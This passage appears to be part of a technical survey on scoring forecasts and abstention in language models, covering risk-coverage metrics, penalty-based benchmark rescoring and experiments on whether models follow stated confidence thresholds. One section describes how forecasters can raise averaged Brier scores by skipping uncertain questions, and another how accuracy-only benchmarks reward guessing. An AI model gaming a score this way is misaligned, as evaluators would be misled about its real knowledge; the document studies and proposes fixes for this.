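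A Murphy diagram plots the score at every threshold instead of averaging across thresholds. For someone betting on deals, B's curve matches A's below 0.4 and C's between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, B's curve stays at zero, as A's does, while C's turns negative. B is therefore at least as good as A and C at every threshold. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a forecaster who does better at every threshold also does better under every proper score.

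The curves of A and C cross. C is the better guide for people with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8, and A is better for everyone else. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that when curves cross, there are always two proper scores that disagree about the ranking. Accuracy and the Brier score already disagree here, since C has the higher accuracy and A has the better Brier score.

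*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that Schervish's result also lets us read miscalibration as a loss from bets. People who bet on C's numbers instead of B's lose an extra 0.05 per negotiation, averaged over all thresholds, which is half of C's miscalibration of 0.10.

### Coverage, selective risk and the area under their curve

A single score does not show whether a model earned it with a few safe answers or with many risky ones. Researchers therefore also report coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Terven and colleagues connect the two to the average score on their scale:

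$$\text{average score} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - t)$$

At $t = 0.75$, B has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%, so its score is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.75) = 0.025, or 0.10 on the penalty scale. The score is positive only if accuracy on the answered questions exceeds $t$. A model that always abstains has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to average over.

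Raising the confidence cutoff usually lowers both coverage and the error rate. The risk-coverage curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the error rate for the most confident 1% of answers, then the most confident 2%, and so on up to 100%. B's curve stays at 20% until coverage reaches 50%, then climbs to 30%. A's is flat at 40% because A is equally confident in every answer. C's is flat at 30%. C separates likely deals from unlikely ones as well as B does, but it is 100% confident in every answer, so its confidence scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold.

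*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls the area under this curve (AURC) a popular summary. It is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. B scores about 0.23, C 0.30 and A 0.40, which seems reasonable. But the AURC has a serious flaw, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) analyses in detail. It gives too much weight to errors near the top of the confidence ranking, because they enter the error rate when it covers very few answers and still count at every higher level of coverage. Among 20 answers, an error in first place adds 72 times as much to the area as an error in last place.

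As a result, a system can have a better AURC than another even though it is less accurate and worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose two systems each give 20 answers, ranked from most to least confident. The first has errors at positions 1, 19 and 20, and the second has errors at positions 9, 10, 11 and 12. The first has higher accuracy (85% against 80%) and a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.50), but the second has a better AURC (0.14 against 0.19, where lower is better).

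Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC because of a few confident errors. The photographs behind those errors were highly ambiguous or had wrong labels, so the AURC was amplifying mistakes in the test data. The same problem can affect scores for forecasts, since the recorded outcomes of real events are sometimes wrong.

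Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of errors by all questions instead of only the answered ones. It is the average share of questions that end in an undetected wrong answer, and it depends on accuracy and AUROC in a simple way:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

The AUROC here compares right answers with wrong ones. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking while the other stays fixed improves the AUGRC. In the example with 20 answers, the AUGRC is about 0.05 for the first system and 0.10 for the second, which is the sensible order. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods on five of six image datasets.

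Papers also compute the AURC differently without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a published comparison but could not tell what range of coverage the original had used to compute the area. The original gave two signals identical values, which fits an area that stops at 73.7% coverage. But it also gave a perfect ranking a value of 0.068, far too high for that range, where a perfect ranking would score about 0.01. The AURC can also change with the order of answers tied in confidence, which is arbitrary, and language models that state round numbers produce many ties.

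Neither area shows who the errors affect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a standard method that picks a confidence cutoff to keep the error rate within a fixed limit. When the mix of question groups shifted moderately between calibration and testing, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

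### Abstaining is different from falling back on the average

Sicilia and colleagues describe their negotiation test as "effectively enabling abstention", although the model gives a probability for every conversation. They mean that, under a proper score, a forecaster who cannot tell how a negotiation will end can give the average outcome, 60%, and expect a skill score of about zero. Unlike an explicit "I don't know", this forecast requires knowing the average and doesn't signal that someone else should take over.

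Under a proper score, a forecaster never gains on average by withholding what it knows. If B gave 60% for the doubtful half instead of 40%, its Brier score there would worsen from 0.24 to 0.28. The threshold score sometimes rewards B for withholding the same information. At $t = 0.75$, B scores best by abstaining on the doubtful half, so readers don't learn that a deal there has only a 40% chance.

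Mixing the two systems carelessly rewards forecasters for skipping uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, consider a platform that averages Brier scores only over the questions a forecaster chose to answer. They prove that a forecaster with an average score of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is at most 50%, should skip every question whose true probability lies between $p$ and $1-p$, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. B, with an average of 0.20, should therefore skip every question between about 28% and 72%. Skipping the doubtful half would improve B's average to 0.16 without improving its forecasts.

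An evaluator can close the loophole by scoring each skipped question as though the forecaster had given the average outcome. B would then score 0.22 after skipping the doubtful half, worse than the 0.20 it gets by answering honestly. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) instead estimates how well a system would have scored if it had been unable to abstain. This is useful when users may later insist on an answer, but by design it gives no credit for abstaining on the right questions.

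### Who should set the threshold

The threshold score requires a confidence threshold, which the question rarely supplies. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidance only ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking. They also give examples of how much the right penalty varies, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. Stating the threshold in the prompt makes the test fair, because the prompt then includes the scoring rule, but developers still have to work out which threshold suits a real user who hasn't named one.

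Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, try to set the cost separately for each of 15,000 questions. Language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked those where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. The researchers turned these choices into a cost $L$ for each question and checked a selection against human judgments. They also charge a cost $C$ for refusing a question that has an answer, since the user must then look elsewhere. Answering is best when

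$$p \ge \frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

With an abstention penalty of $C = 0$ and an error penalty of $L = 9$, the threshold is the familiar 0.9. With $C = 2$, UtilityBench's main setting, it falls to 0.7, and the model should always answer any question whose error penalty is 2 or less. The right threshold therefore depends as much on the penalty for abstaining as on the penalty for an error. UtilityBench makes both penalties explicit, but language models judge the error penalty and the researchers choose the abstention penalty.

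Another objection is that a program that always replies "I don't know" scores zero, which can beat the score of a capable model. Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on factual questions, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Those models did answer too often for the stated penalties. But a system can also score zero despite having useful knowledge. At $t = 0.9$, A, B and the program that always abstains all score zero, although only B can tell promising negotiations from doubtful ones.

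A high confidence threshold is a particular problem when outcomes are hard to predict. If no available information can push the probability of either outcome above 90%, every well-calibrated forecaster abstains on every question at that threshold, and the test cannot distinguish between them. Reporting coverage would show only that they all abstained, whereas a lower threshold or a proper score would show which of them knew more.

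Abstention can also discard a useful forecast. Suppose a bridge closes on 1% of days and a well-calibrated model gives a 50% chance that it will close tomorrow. With an abstention threshold of 0.5 or higher, the model gains nothing by answering "yes" or "no". If it abstains, a driver will go on assuming 1%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.49. Hearing "50%" would lower the driver's expected score to 0.25, and the driver may well take another route. Users can apply any abstention threshold to a stated probability, but they cannot recover the probability from an abstention.

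For predictions of events, a stated probability is therefore better than an abstention when the user can interpret it and the model is well calibrated. Calibration is essential because anyone who applied a threshold of 0.9 to C's forecasts would act on all of them. Explicit abstention is more useful when the output has to be a single answer or action, or when a better-informed person is ready to step in.

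### How much data a threshold costs

A threshold sets when a model should answer, but the model must still learn from its training data which answers it can rely on. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, proves a theorem on how much data this takes. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions with settled answers. It compares the best possible learner that may abstain with the best one that must always answer, by how far each falls short of a perfect score of 1 in the worst case.

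The option to abstain brings no gain when $t \le 0.5$, because a random guess between two answers is right half the time and so scores at least as well on average as abstaining. Above 0.5, the gain depends on what the model has to learn.

The benefit of being able to abstain is largest for arbitrary facts, where knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. An abstention falls 1 point short of a perfect score. A wrong answer falls $1/(1-t)$ points short, which is 2, 4 and 10 points at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A guess about an unseen fact is wrong half the time, so it falls 1, 2 and 5 points short on average. The option to abstain makes no difference to the worst-case shortfall at $t = 0.5$, but reduces it by a factor of exactly 2 at $t = 0.75$ and 5 at $t = 0.9$. If 8% of the questions concern facts that were missing from the training data, a model that abstains on those and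 gets the rest right scores 0.92 at every threshold. If it guesses on them instead, it scores 0.84 on average at $t = 0.75$ and 0.60 at $t = 0.9$.

Abstention helps much less when the uncertainty concerns rare exceptions to a rule. If an unseen case has a 10% chance of being an exception, then at $t = 0.9$ following the rule loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average, the same as abstaining. Small differences between tasks can determine how much abstaining helps. For a rule with one unknown cutoff, such as "everyone above a certain age qualifies", the gain from abstaining grows in proportion to $1/(1-t)$. For a rule with two unknown cutoffs, such as "everyone between two ages qualifies", the gain stays below a fixed limit once there are enough examples, however high $t$ is. With two cutoffs, the data needed for a given score grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-t)$, which rises from 4 at $t = 0.75$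 to 10 at $t = 0.9$.

Jiang's result holds for every set of yes-or-no rules, up to constant factors, so no single answer to how much abstention helps applies to all of them. It assumes that the training examples contain no errors and that identical questions always have the same answer. Negotiations violate the second assumption, because two buyers can write the same messages and decide differently. More examples would help a model estimate the 40% chance of a deal in the doubtful half more precisely, but without new information about the individual buyers, "no deal" would still be right only 60% of the time. At $t = 0.75$, the model should therefore keep abstaining there no matter how many negotiations it has seen.

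## What happens to benchmark results when wrong answers cost more than no answer

Most benchmarks for language models report accuracy, which is the threshold score at $t = 0$, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge. Model A answers "I don't know" when unsure, and model B always guesses. B scores higher because some of its guesses are correct by luck.

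Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also found that, of ten influential benchmarks they checked, nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower (3 or 4 points) than an answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

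Models often have to guess or abstain because their training data has gaps. Under simplifying assumptions, the article proves a lower limit on how often a calibrated model gives false answers about arbitrary facts after its initial training on text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can replace such errors with abstentions, but it usually replaces a few right answers too. This lowers accuracy, so a developer who selects methods by accuracy will tend to reject that training.

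### Four frontier models under stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty in the prompt would remove this obstacle. In February 2026 they gave 4,326 short factual questions from the benchmark SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions have settled answers, such as the years a certain politician was vice president, so they test answer uncertainty.

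To make the models more cautious, a simple check has each model answer twice and judge whether its two answers agree. If they do not, the system replies "I don't know". When the prompt gave no scoring rule, this check lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 for each error, it raised all four scores, including GPT-5's, which rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

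When the prompt stated the rule, the check helped every model at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the prompt forbids abstaining, so the gain comes from the system picking the better of the two answers instead.

The models' scores without the check show how much the ranking depends on the penalty. Moon quotes the figures for the two highest penalties, which correspond to thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9:

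| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers when the prompt stated no rule. Claude was wrong on about 30% of the questions and right on 37%, so it declined about a third of them. Gemini declined about 1%. Claude ranks last on accuracy, but its abstentions raise it to second place when wrong answers carry a penalty of 1 that the prompt doesn't mention. When the prompt states this penalty, Claude is last again because GPT-5's and Grok's scores improve more than Claude's.

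At a penalty of 9, the order changes completely, with Claude first and Gemini last. If Gemini's accuracy was between 50% and 73%, its score of −1.50 implies that it still got 22% to 25% of all questions wrong. It lost nine points for each of those errors, which outweighed the points it gained from knowing more answers.

Kalai and colleagues report that, with one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose. A rough rescoring from the table, using a penalty of 9, gives GPT-5 an average of about −3.5 when the prompt stated no rule, compared with −1.34 when it stated the penalty. Gemini improved only from about −1.8 to −1.5. All four models adjusted too little, since they would have scored better, at zero, by always abstaining at both of the higher thresholds. The comparison between companies is loose because the researchers used default settings and did not equalise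 cost or computing time.

### Rescoring a published result by hand

Anyone can do this rescoring when a developer publishes the shares of right, wrong and declined answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the first paper, gives them for two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA. The last three columns are calculated from those shares:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
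|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |

At $t = 0.5$ an error subtracts one point, as much as a right answer adds, so the newer model scores 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04. At $t = 0.75$ an error subtracts three points, and the score is 0.22 − 3 × 0.26 = −0.56. The older model leads only on accuracy, by 2 percentage points, and its error rate is 49 percentage points higher. The newer model therefore moves ahead at any penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04 points per error, which is the penalty at a threshold of about 4%.

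At $t = 0.5$, neither model beats a program that always abstains. The newer model is right on 46% of the questions it answers and the older one on 24%, so the highest thresholds at which they would break even are 0.46 and 0.24.

These scores come from answers to a prompt that stated no penalty. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, they also tried a prompt that told the models never to abstain. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini without that instruction (16.0% against 20.6%) but more accurate with it (21.8% against 20.2%).

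The rerun also suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong. When its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its rate of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its rate of wrong answers rose by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, it got only about 9% of the newly answered questions right.

Some developers already penalise errors in their own reports. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This scoring sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question, however serious the error would be.

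### Do models follow the threshold?

A model that abstains more under a stated rule may be comparing its confidence with the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon designed an experiment in November 2026 to tell these apart. It covers OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each at three successive stages of training, for a total of 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It uses 1,000 questions with settled answers, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure.

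The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below $t$ and says that an abstention earns $t$ points. At $t = 0.75$, all 12 models scored below zero, between −0.23 and −1.08. They may have ignored the threshold, but a model can also score badly because it cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly.

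On 500 of the questions, Moon then added a line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Although raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the penalty for errors, it lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. With the line, abstention had little room to rise. But in four other open models, where abstention stayed between 38% and 66%, the same change in threshold raised it by at most 3.4 points.

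Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At $t = 0.75$, abstention fell to 9% when the model was told to reply in a few words, and rose to 55% when permission to say "I don't know" replaced the whole rule.

Moon also checked each question separately. A model that declines a question at $t = 0.75$ should also decline it at $t = 0.9$, unless its confidence in its answer has changed. Without the extra line, the models made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Random variation could explain some of these reversals, and the threshold in the prompt might alter a model's confidence.

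With the extra line there were few reversals, because the models declined nearly everything at every threshold. Declining that often would be compliant for a model that assigned almost all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, but those estimates would be far too low. When Moon estimated the probabilities from labelled answers, 46% of the answers had more than a 50% chance of being right, and 71% of those were right.

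### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow the threshold only because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon gave the model that probability. The prompt showed a question, the model's own earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the scoring rule. The model then had to either give that answer or abstain.

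Under the rule, a model at 70% should answer when $t = 0.5$ and abstain when $t = 0.9$. At 40% it should abstain at both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer at both. Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell between the two thresholds in cases where the right choice changes, then subtracted the fall in cases where it does not. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

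A model may also score low, at only 0.22, if its probability of answering rises gradually around the correct threshold. Moon therefore also estimated each model's own threshold, the supplied probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the final OLMo 3, this threshold rose from 55% at $t = 0.5$ to 68% at $t = 0.9$, which was the right direction but not far enough. For Tulu 3, the threshold moved in the wrong direction.

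Some models did better when the prompt described only an abstract quiz and left out the actual question and answer. The Tulu 3 versions scored 0.30 to 0.51 this way, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when the question and answer were included. They could apply the rule to some extent, but did so much less when shown their own answer. Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 even with real questions. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

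### Applying the threshold from outside

The alternative is to let a separate program decide. Moon told the model always to answer, then asked it in a new chat whether that answer was correct and read off the token probability of "True". After recalibration with an increasing step function fitted on labelled answers, the program released the answer only if the result exceeded $t$. A higher threshold can then never increase the number of answers. The averages below use the same 500 questions, and the scores are converted to the scale on which always abstaining earns zero:

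| Threshold | Answered: "I abstain" line | Answered: external threshold | Score: "I abstain" line | Score: external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The external threshold clearly helps at 0.5, mostly because it releases many more answers. At 0.75 the difference is within the margin of error. Both methods score far below a perfect selector, which would release exactly the correct answers and score about 0.47 at every threshold.

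The table also overstates how well the external threshold works, because the labels for recalibration came from the same set of questions (though never from the answer being scored). Moon repeated the test with labels from one dataset and questions from the other. With TriviaQA labels, the program answered 29% of the PopQA questions at $t = 0.75$ and scored below zero, about 0.28 points worse than the "I abstain" line. Fewer than three quarters of those answers were right, although the program had estimated that each had a more than 75% chance of being right.

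In the other direction, the program was too cautious. It still beat the "I abstain" line by about 0.21 points at 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75.

### Training the decision into the model

Moon also tried to teach the final OLMo 3 to apply the threshold itself through supervised fine-tuning on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The target for each question was an answer if the recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold in the prompt, and "I don't know" otherwise. The training examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

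The fine-tuned model answered 31% of test questions at $t = 0.5$, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75, another unseen threshold, it answered 1%. Adding a request for a short reply raised the share answered to between 93% and 94%, so the learned abstention depended on the exact form of the prompt.

A second version, trained at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, behaved more sensibly. It answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, and reversed itself on only 0.1% of questions. At thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training, it scored 0.08 and 0.05 points higher than always abstaining. At 0.75 it scored about zero, and it again answered 93% of the questions when asked for a short reply. Moon trained this version once, on 50% more examples than the first, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason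 for the improvement.

Moon's third approach trained the model's stated confidence and left the decision whether to answer to a program. It failed on OLMo 3 because two of the three trained versions learned to say "29%" after almost every answer. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values. Applying a threshold to those values gave a score of 0.07 at $t = 0.75$. Training the decision directly also helped this model, raising its score at the same unseen threshold from −0.05 to 0.09. These results come from a single training run, tested on 500 questions, but they suggest that the method alone did not cause the failure on OLMo 3.

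### Penalties and rewards in the prompt

Two other studies of payoffs in the prompt seem to disagree about whether models respond to them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty for an error as high as 100 points and found that abstention hardly changed. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 99%. Their test, RiskEval, covers ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Also telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

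Applying the correct threshold to the models' stated probabilities afterwards improved all ten scores on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on the scale that gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. The ranking also changed, with Gemini-3-Flash falling from first to joint fifth.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it when deciding whether to answer. Their results on the science questions support this, since the external threshold again improved every model's score and nine of the ten scored above zero. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' confidence estimates were poor. All ten models still scored below zero with the external threshold, so always abstaining would have been better. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% there, with an ECE of 0.84.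 GPT-5-nano improved the most, from −0.69 to almost zero, but its average confidence was only 51%, so a threshold above 90% would withhold most of its answers.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a much stronger response with a prompt that pays for abstaining. The full prompt asks for a stated probability, announces the payoffs and adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In one series of tests on all 14,267 PopQA questions, they left out the principles, gave GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward $\gamma$ for abstaining. Answering then pays when

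$$p - (1-p) > \gamma, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1+\gamma}{2}$$

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% |

The model responded far more to the existence of a reward for abstaining than to its size. Offering the smallest reward, 0.2, reduced the share of questions it answered by 16 percentage points, although it raised the threshold for answering by only 10. Increasing the reward to 0.8 raised the threshold by another 30 points but reduced the share answered by only another 4.

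This largely reconciles the two studies, because RiskEval always gave zero for abstaining and varied only the penalty. Zong and colleagues also tried a penalty of 100, and it had no more effect than in RiskEval. GPT-5 mini avoided 47% of its errors by abstaining, compared with 48% at a penalty of 1. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should have declined every question, but it still answered about two thirds of those it would get right.

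With the five principles added to the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered even fewer questions when the reward for abstaining was 0.4, down from 69% to 56%. The share of those answers that were wrong fell from 42% to 36%. The model averaged 0.34 points per question with the full prompt, up from 0.24 without the principles, but it would have averaged 0.40 by abstaining every time.

### Which questions a model declines

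An abstention rate of 50% can come from a model that withholds its worst answers or from one that abstains at random. Zong and colleagues distinguish the two by asking the model for its best guess after every abstention. They then take the share of wrong answers that the model withheld and subtract the share of right answers that it withheld. A model that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1, and one that abstains at random scores about 0, whatever its abstention rate.

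With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, for a score of 0.44. A simpler prompt that only invited "I don't know" made Llama-3-8B abstain on 99.8% of questions. It scored 0.006 because it withheld right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

On the same measure, Zong and colleagues compared the elaborate prompt with ranking answers by stated confidence and releasing the same number of answers as the prompt did. Ranking did better for GPT-5 mini (0.48 against 0.44), while the prompt did better for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (0.38 against 0.33) and Llama-3-8B (0.49 against 0.28). They report that the prompt gave an average improvement of 28.7%, which comes mainly from Llama's 78%.

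A model can abstain on most questions and still choose badly which ones to answer, so a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that it is careful. On 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, Moon found that the final OLMo 3 abstained 88% of the time at $t = 0.75$. It answered the other 24 questions and got all of them wrong, which gives a score of −24 × 3 / 200 = −0.36.

Even the abstention rate is uncertain when replies are vague. A language model grader counted 20% of the replies from one experimental version of OLMo 3 as abstentions, while a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%. Moon therefore recommends reporting not only the rate but also how abstentions were counted, whether decisions change with the threshold, and which questions the model answers.

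Asking a model that abstained for its best guess works well here because each question has a settled answer, so a wrong guess shows that the abstention prevented an error. But in a negotiation with a 60% chance of a deal, a prediction of "deal" will be wrong 40% of the time even if the model has judged the situation perfectly. Testers would need many such cases to tell whether a model abstains on the negotiations that are hardest to predict.

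## Fine-tuning small models to forecast how conversations end

The claim that fine-tuning can make a small model match one ten times its size comes from FortUne Dial, a benchmark of unfinished conversations that Sicilia and colleagues released in February 2024. They tested models from 2023: GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 70 billion parameters (7B and 70B), the 7B model Zephyr, which learned partly by imitating larger models, and a 1B relative of Llama-2. All of these are far behind today's models, so their scores are out of date, but the comparisons between training methods still show when tuning helped and when it did harm.

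### Eight kinds of conversation

The benchmark combines eight existing datasets. Only three involve dividing goods or haggling over a price, and in four the outcome depends heavily on how the speakers feel.

| Conversation | Outcome to forecast | Average turns | Split that tests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editing disputes | Personal attack | 6 | Easy |
| Dividing up items | Deal | 5 | Easy |
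| Craigslist sales | Buyer gets the best deal | 10 | Medium |
| Wikipedia deletion debates | Article deleted | 9 | Medium |
| Dividing camping supplies | Both sides happy | 11 | Medium |
| Reddit arguments | Personal attack | 5 | Hard |
| Appeals for charity | Donation | 21 | Hard |
| Courtroom hearings | Petitioner wins | 218 | Hard |

The researchers cut each conversation off at a random point, after at least two turns, and asked each model for the probability of the outcome. Every model saw the same test conversations, cut at the same points, with up to 550 from each dataset.

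To find out whether a learned skill carries over, the researchers tuned models on some datasets and tested them on others left out of training. In the easy split, the test data resemble the training data. For example, the Wikipedia editing disputes in the test data share a setting with the deletion debates and an outcome with the Reddit arguments. The medium split shares some topics but no outcomes. In the hard split, no test dataset shares a topic with any training dataset, so a model trained on haggling and Wikipedia discussions has to forecast court decisions. The only shared outcome is a personal attack, which can occur in both the Reddit arguments used for testing and the Wikipedia editing disputes used for training. Each dataset is left out in exactly one split, so an average over the three splits covers all eight datasets once.

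### Tuning the token probability

Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler of the two training methods, raises the probability of whichever token, "yes" or "no", turned out to be correct. Its loss is the log score.

A model always assigns some probability to words other than "yes" and "no". If "yes" gets 60%, "no" 38% and everything else 2%, one could report the plain 60% or an adjusted 61.2%, which is 60% divided by 98%. When the other words have a total share $s$, the plain figure is $(1-s)$ times the adjusted one, so the two differ by at most $s$. Sicilia and colleagues estimated that the difference was at most about 1 percentage point on average in their tuned models, and used the plain figure.

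The fine-tuning used QLoRA, which compresses a model's original parameters, keeps them fixed, and trains small matrices added to them. Each run took one night on four graphics cards. In each of five passes, the model trained on 750 conversations from every training dataset, cut off at new random points, for a total of about 19,000 to 23,000 partial conversations across all passes. A second version drew up to 5,000 conversations per dataset, about four times as much data overall, but this gave large datasets more weight than small ones.

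### Rewarding a stated probability

For stated probabilities, the researchers used reinforcement learning with the log score as the reward. The model did not learn from its own forecasts, as it usually would. Another source, the reference, proposed them instead. This is called off-policy learning, and it lets researchers decide which forecasts the model gets to learn from. The training program adjusts the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

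$$\nabla_\theta \mathbf{E}[R] = \mathbf{E}\left[R(T)\cdot\frac{\mu_\theta(T)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(T)}\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \mu_\theta(T)\right]$$

where $T$ is the proposed text, such as "70%", and $R(T)$ is its reward. The probability that the model itself would write this text is $\mu_\theta(T)$, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}(T)$ is the probability that the reference proposes it. The last factor is the change in parameters that would make the text more likely. Log-score rewards are never positive, so each update makes the proposed text less likely, but it does so much more strongly for a bad forecast than for a good one. The good forecasts gain by comparison.

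The fraction in the middle, the importance ratio, corrects for the difference between the reference and the model. If the reference proposes "70%" half the time and the model would write it one time in ten, the ratio is 0.2, and the proposal counts for a fifth as much. Very large or small ratios can make training unstable, so the program clips them. In the setting that worked best, the limits were 0.5 and 1.5, so the 0.2 would become 0.5.

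Sicilia and colleagues tried three references:

- The explorer proposes random forecasts around the dataset's average outcome. It counts the successes in 20 simulated draws, so if 60% of conversations end in a deal, most proposals fall between about 50% and 70%.
- The exploiter takes the forecasts of a model whose token probabilities have already been tuned and writes them out as text.
- The quantizer sorts the training conversations of each dataset into ten clusters, using the model's internal representation of them, and proposes the average outcome of the cluster. If 14 of 20 similar conversations ended in a deal, it proposes 70% for each of them.

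The formula is exact only if the reference assigns nonzero probability to every text the model might write. The exploiter and the quantizer don't meet this condition because they always produce the same number for a given conversation, and clipping adds further error. Their updates are therefore heuristic and not guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

### How much the average is worth

Two simple ways to help a model before any fine-tuning are to recalibrate its forecasts with a temperature and a bias, and to state in the prompt how often this type of conversation ends in the outcome. Sicilia and colleagues call this rate a prior. They tested the correct rate and also deliberately wrong ones, to imitate a poor human guess. The wrong rates lay outside the range that a sample of 50 conversations would support. For an outcome that happens half the time, they were below about 36% or above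 about 64%.

The paper multiplies Brier scores by 100, so always saying 50% scores 25. Lower is better.

| Untuned model | No help | Wrong average in prompt | Right average in prompt | Right average and recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated | 23.8 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 20.7 |
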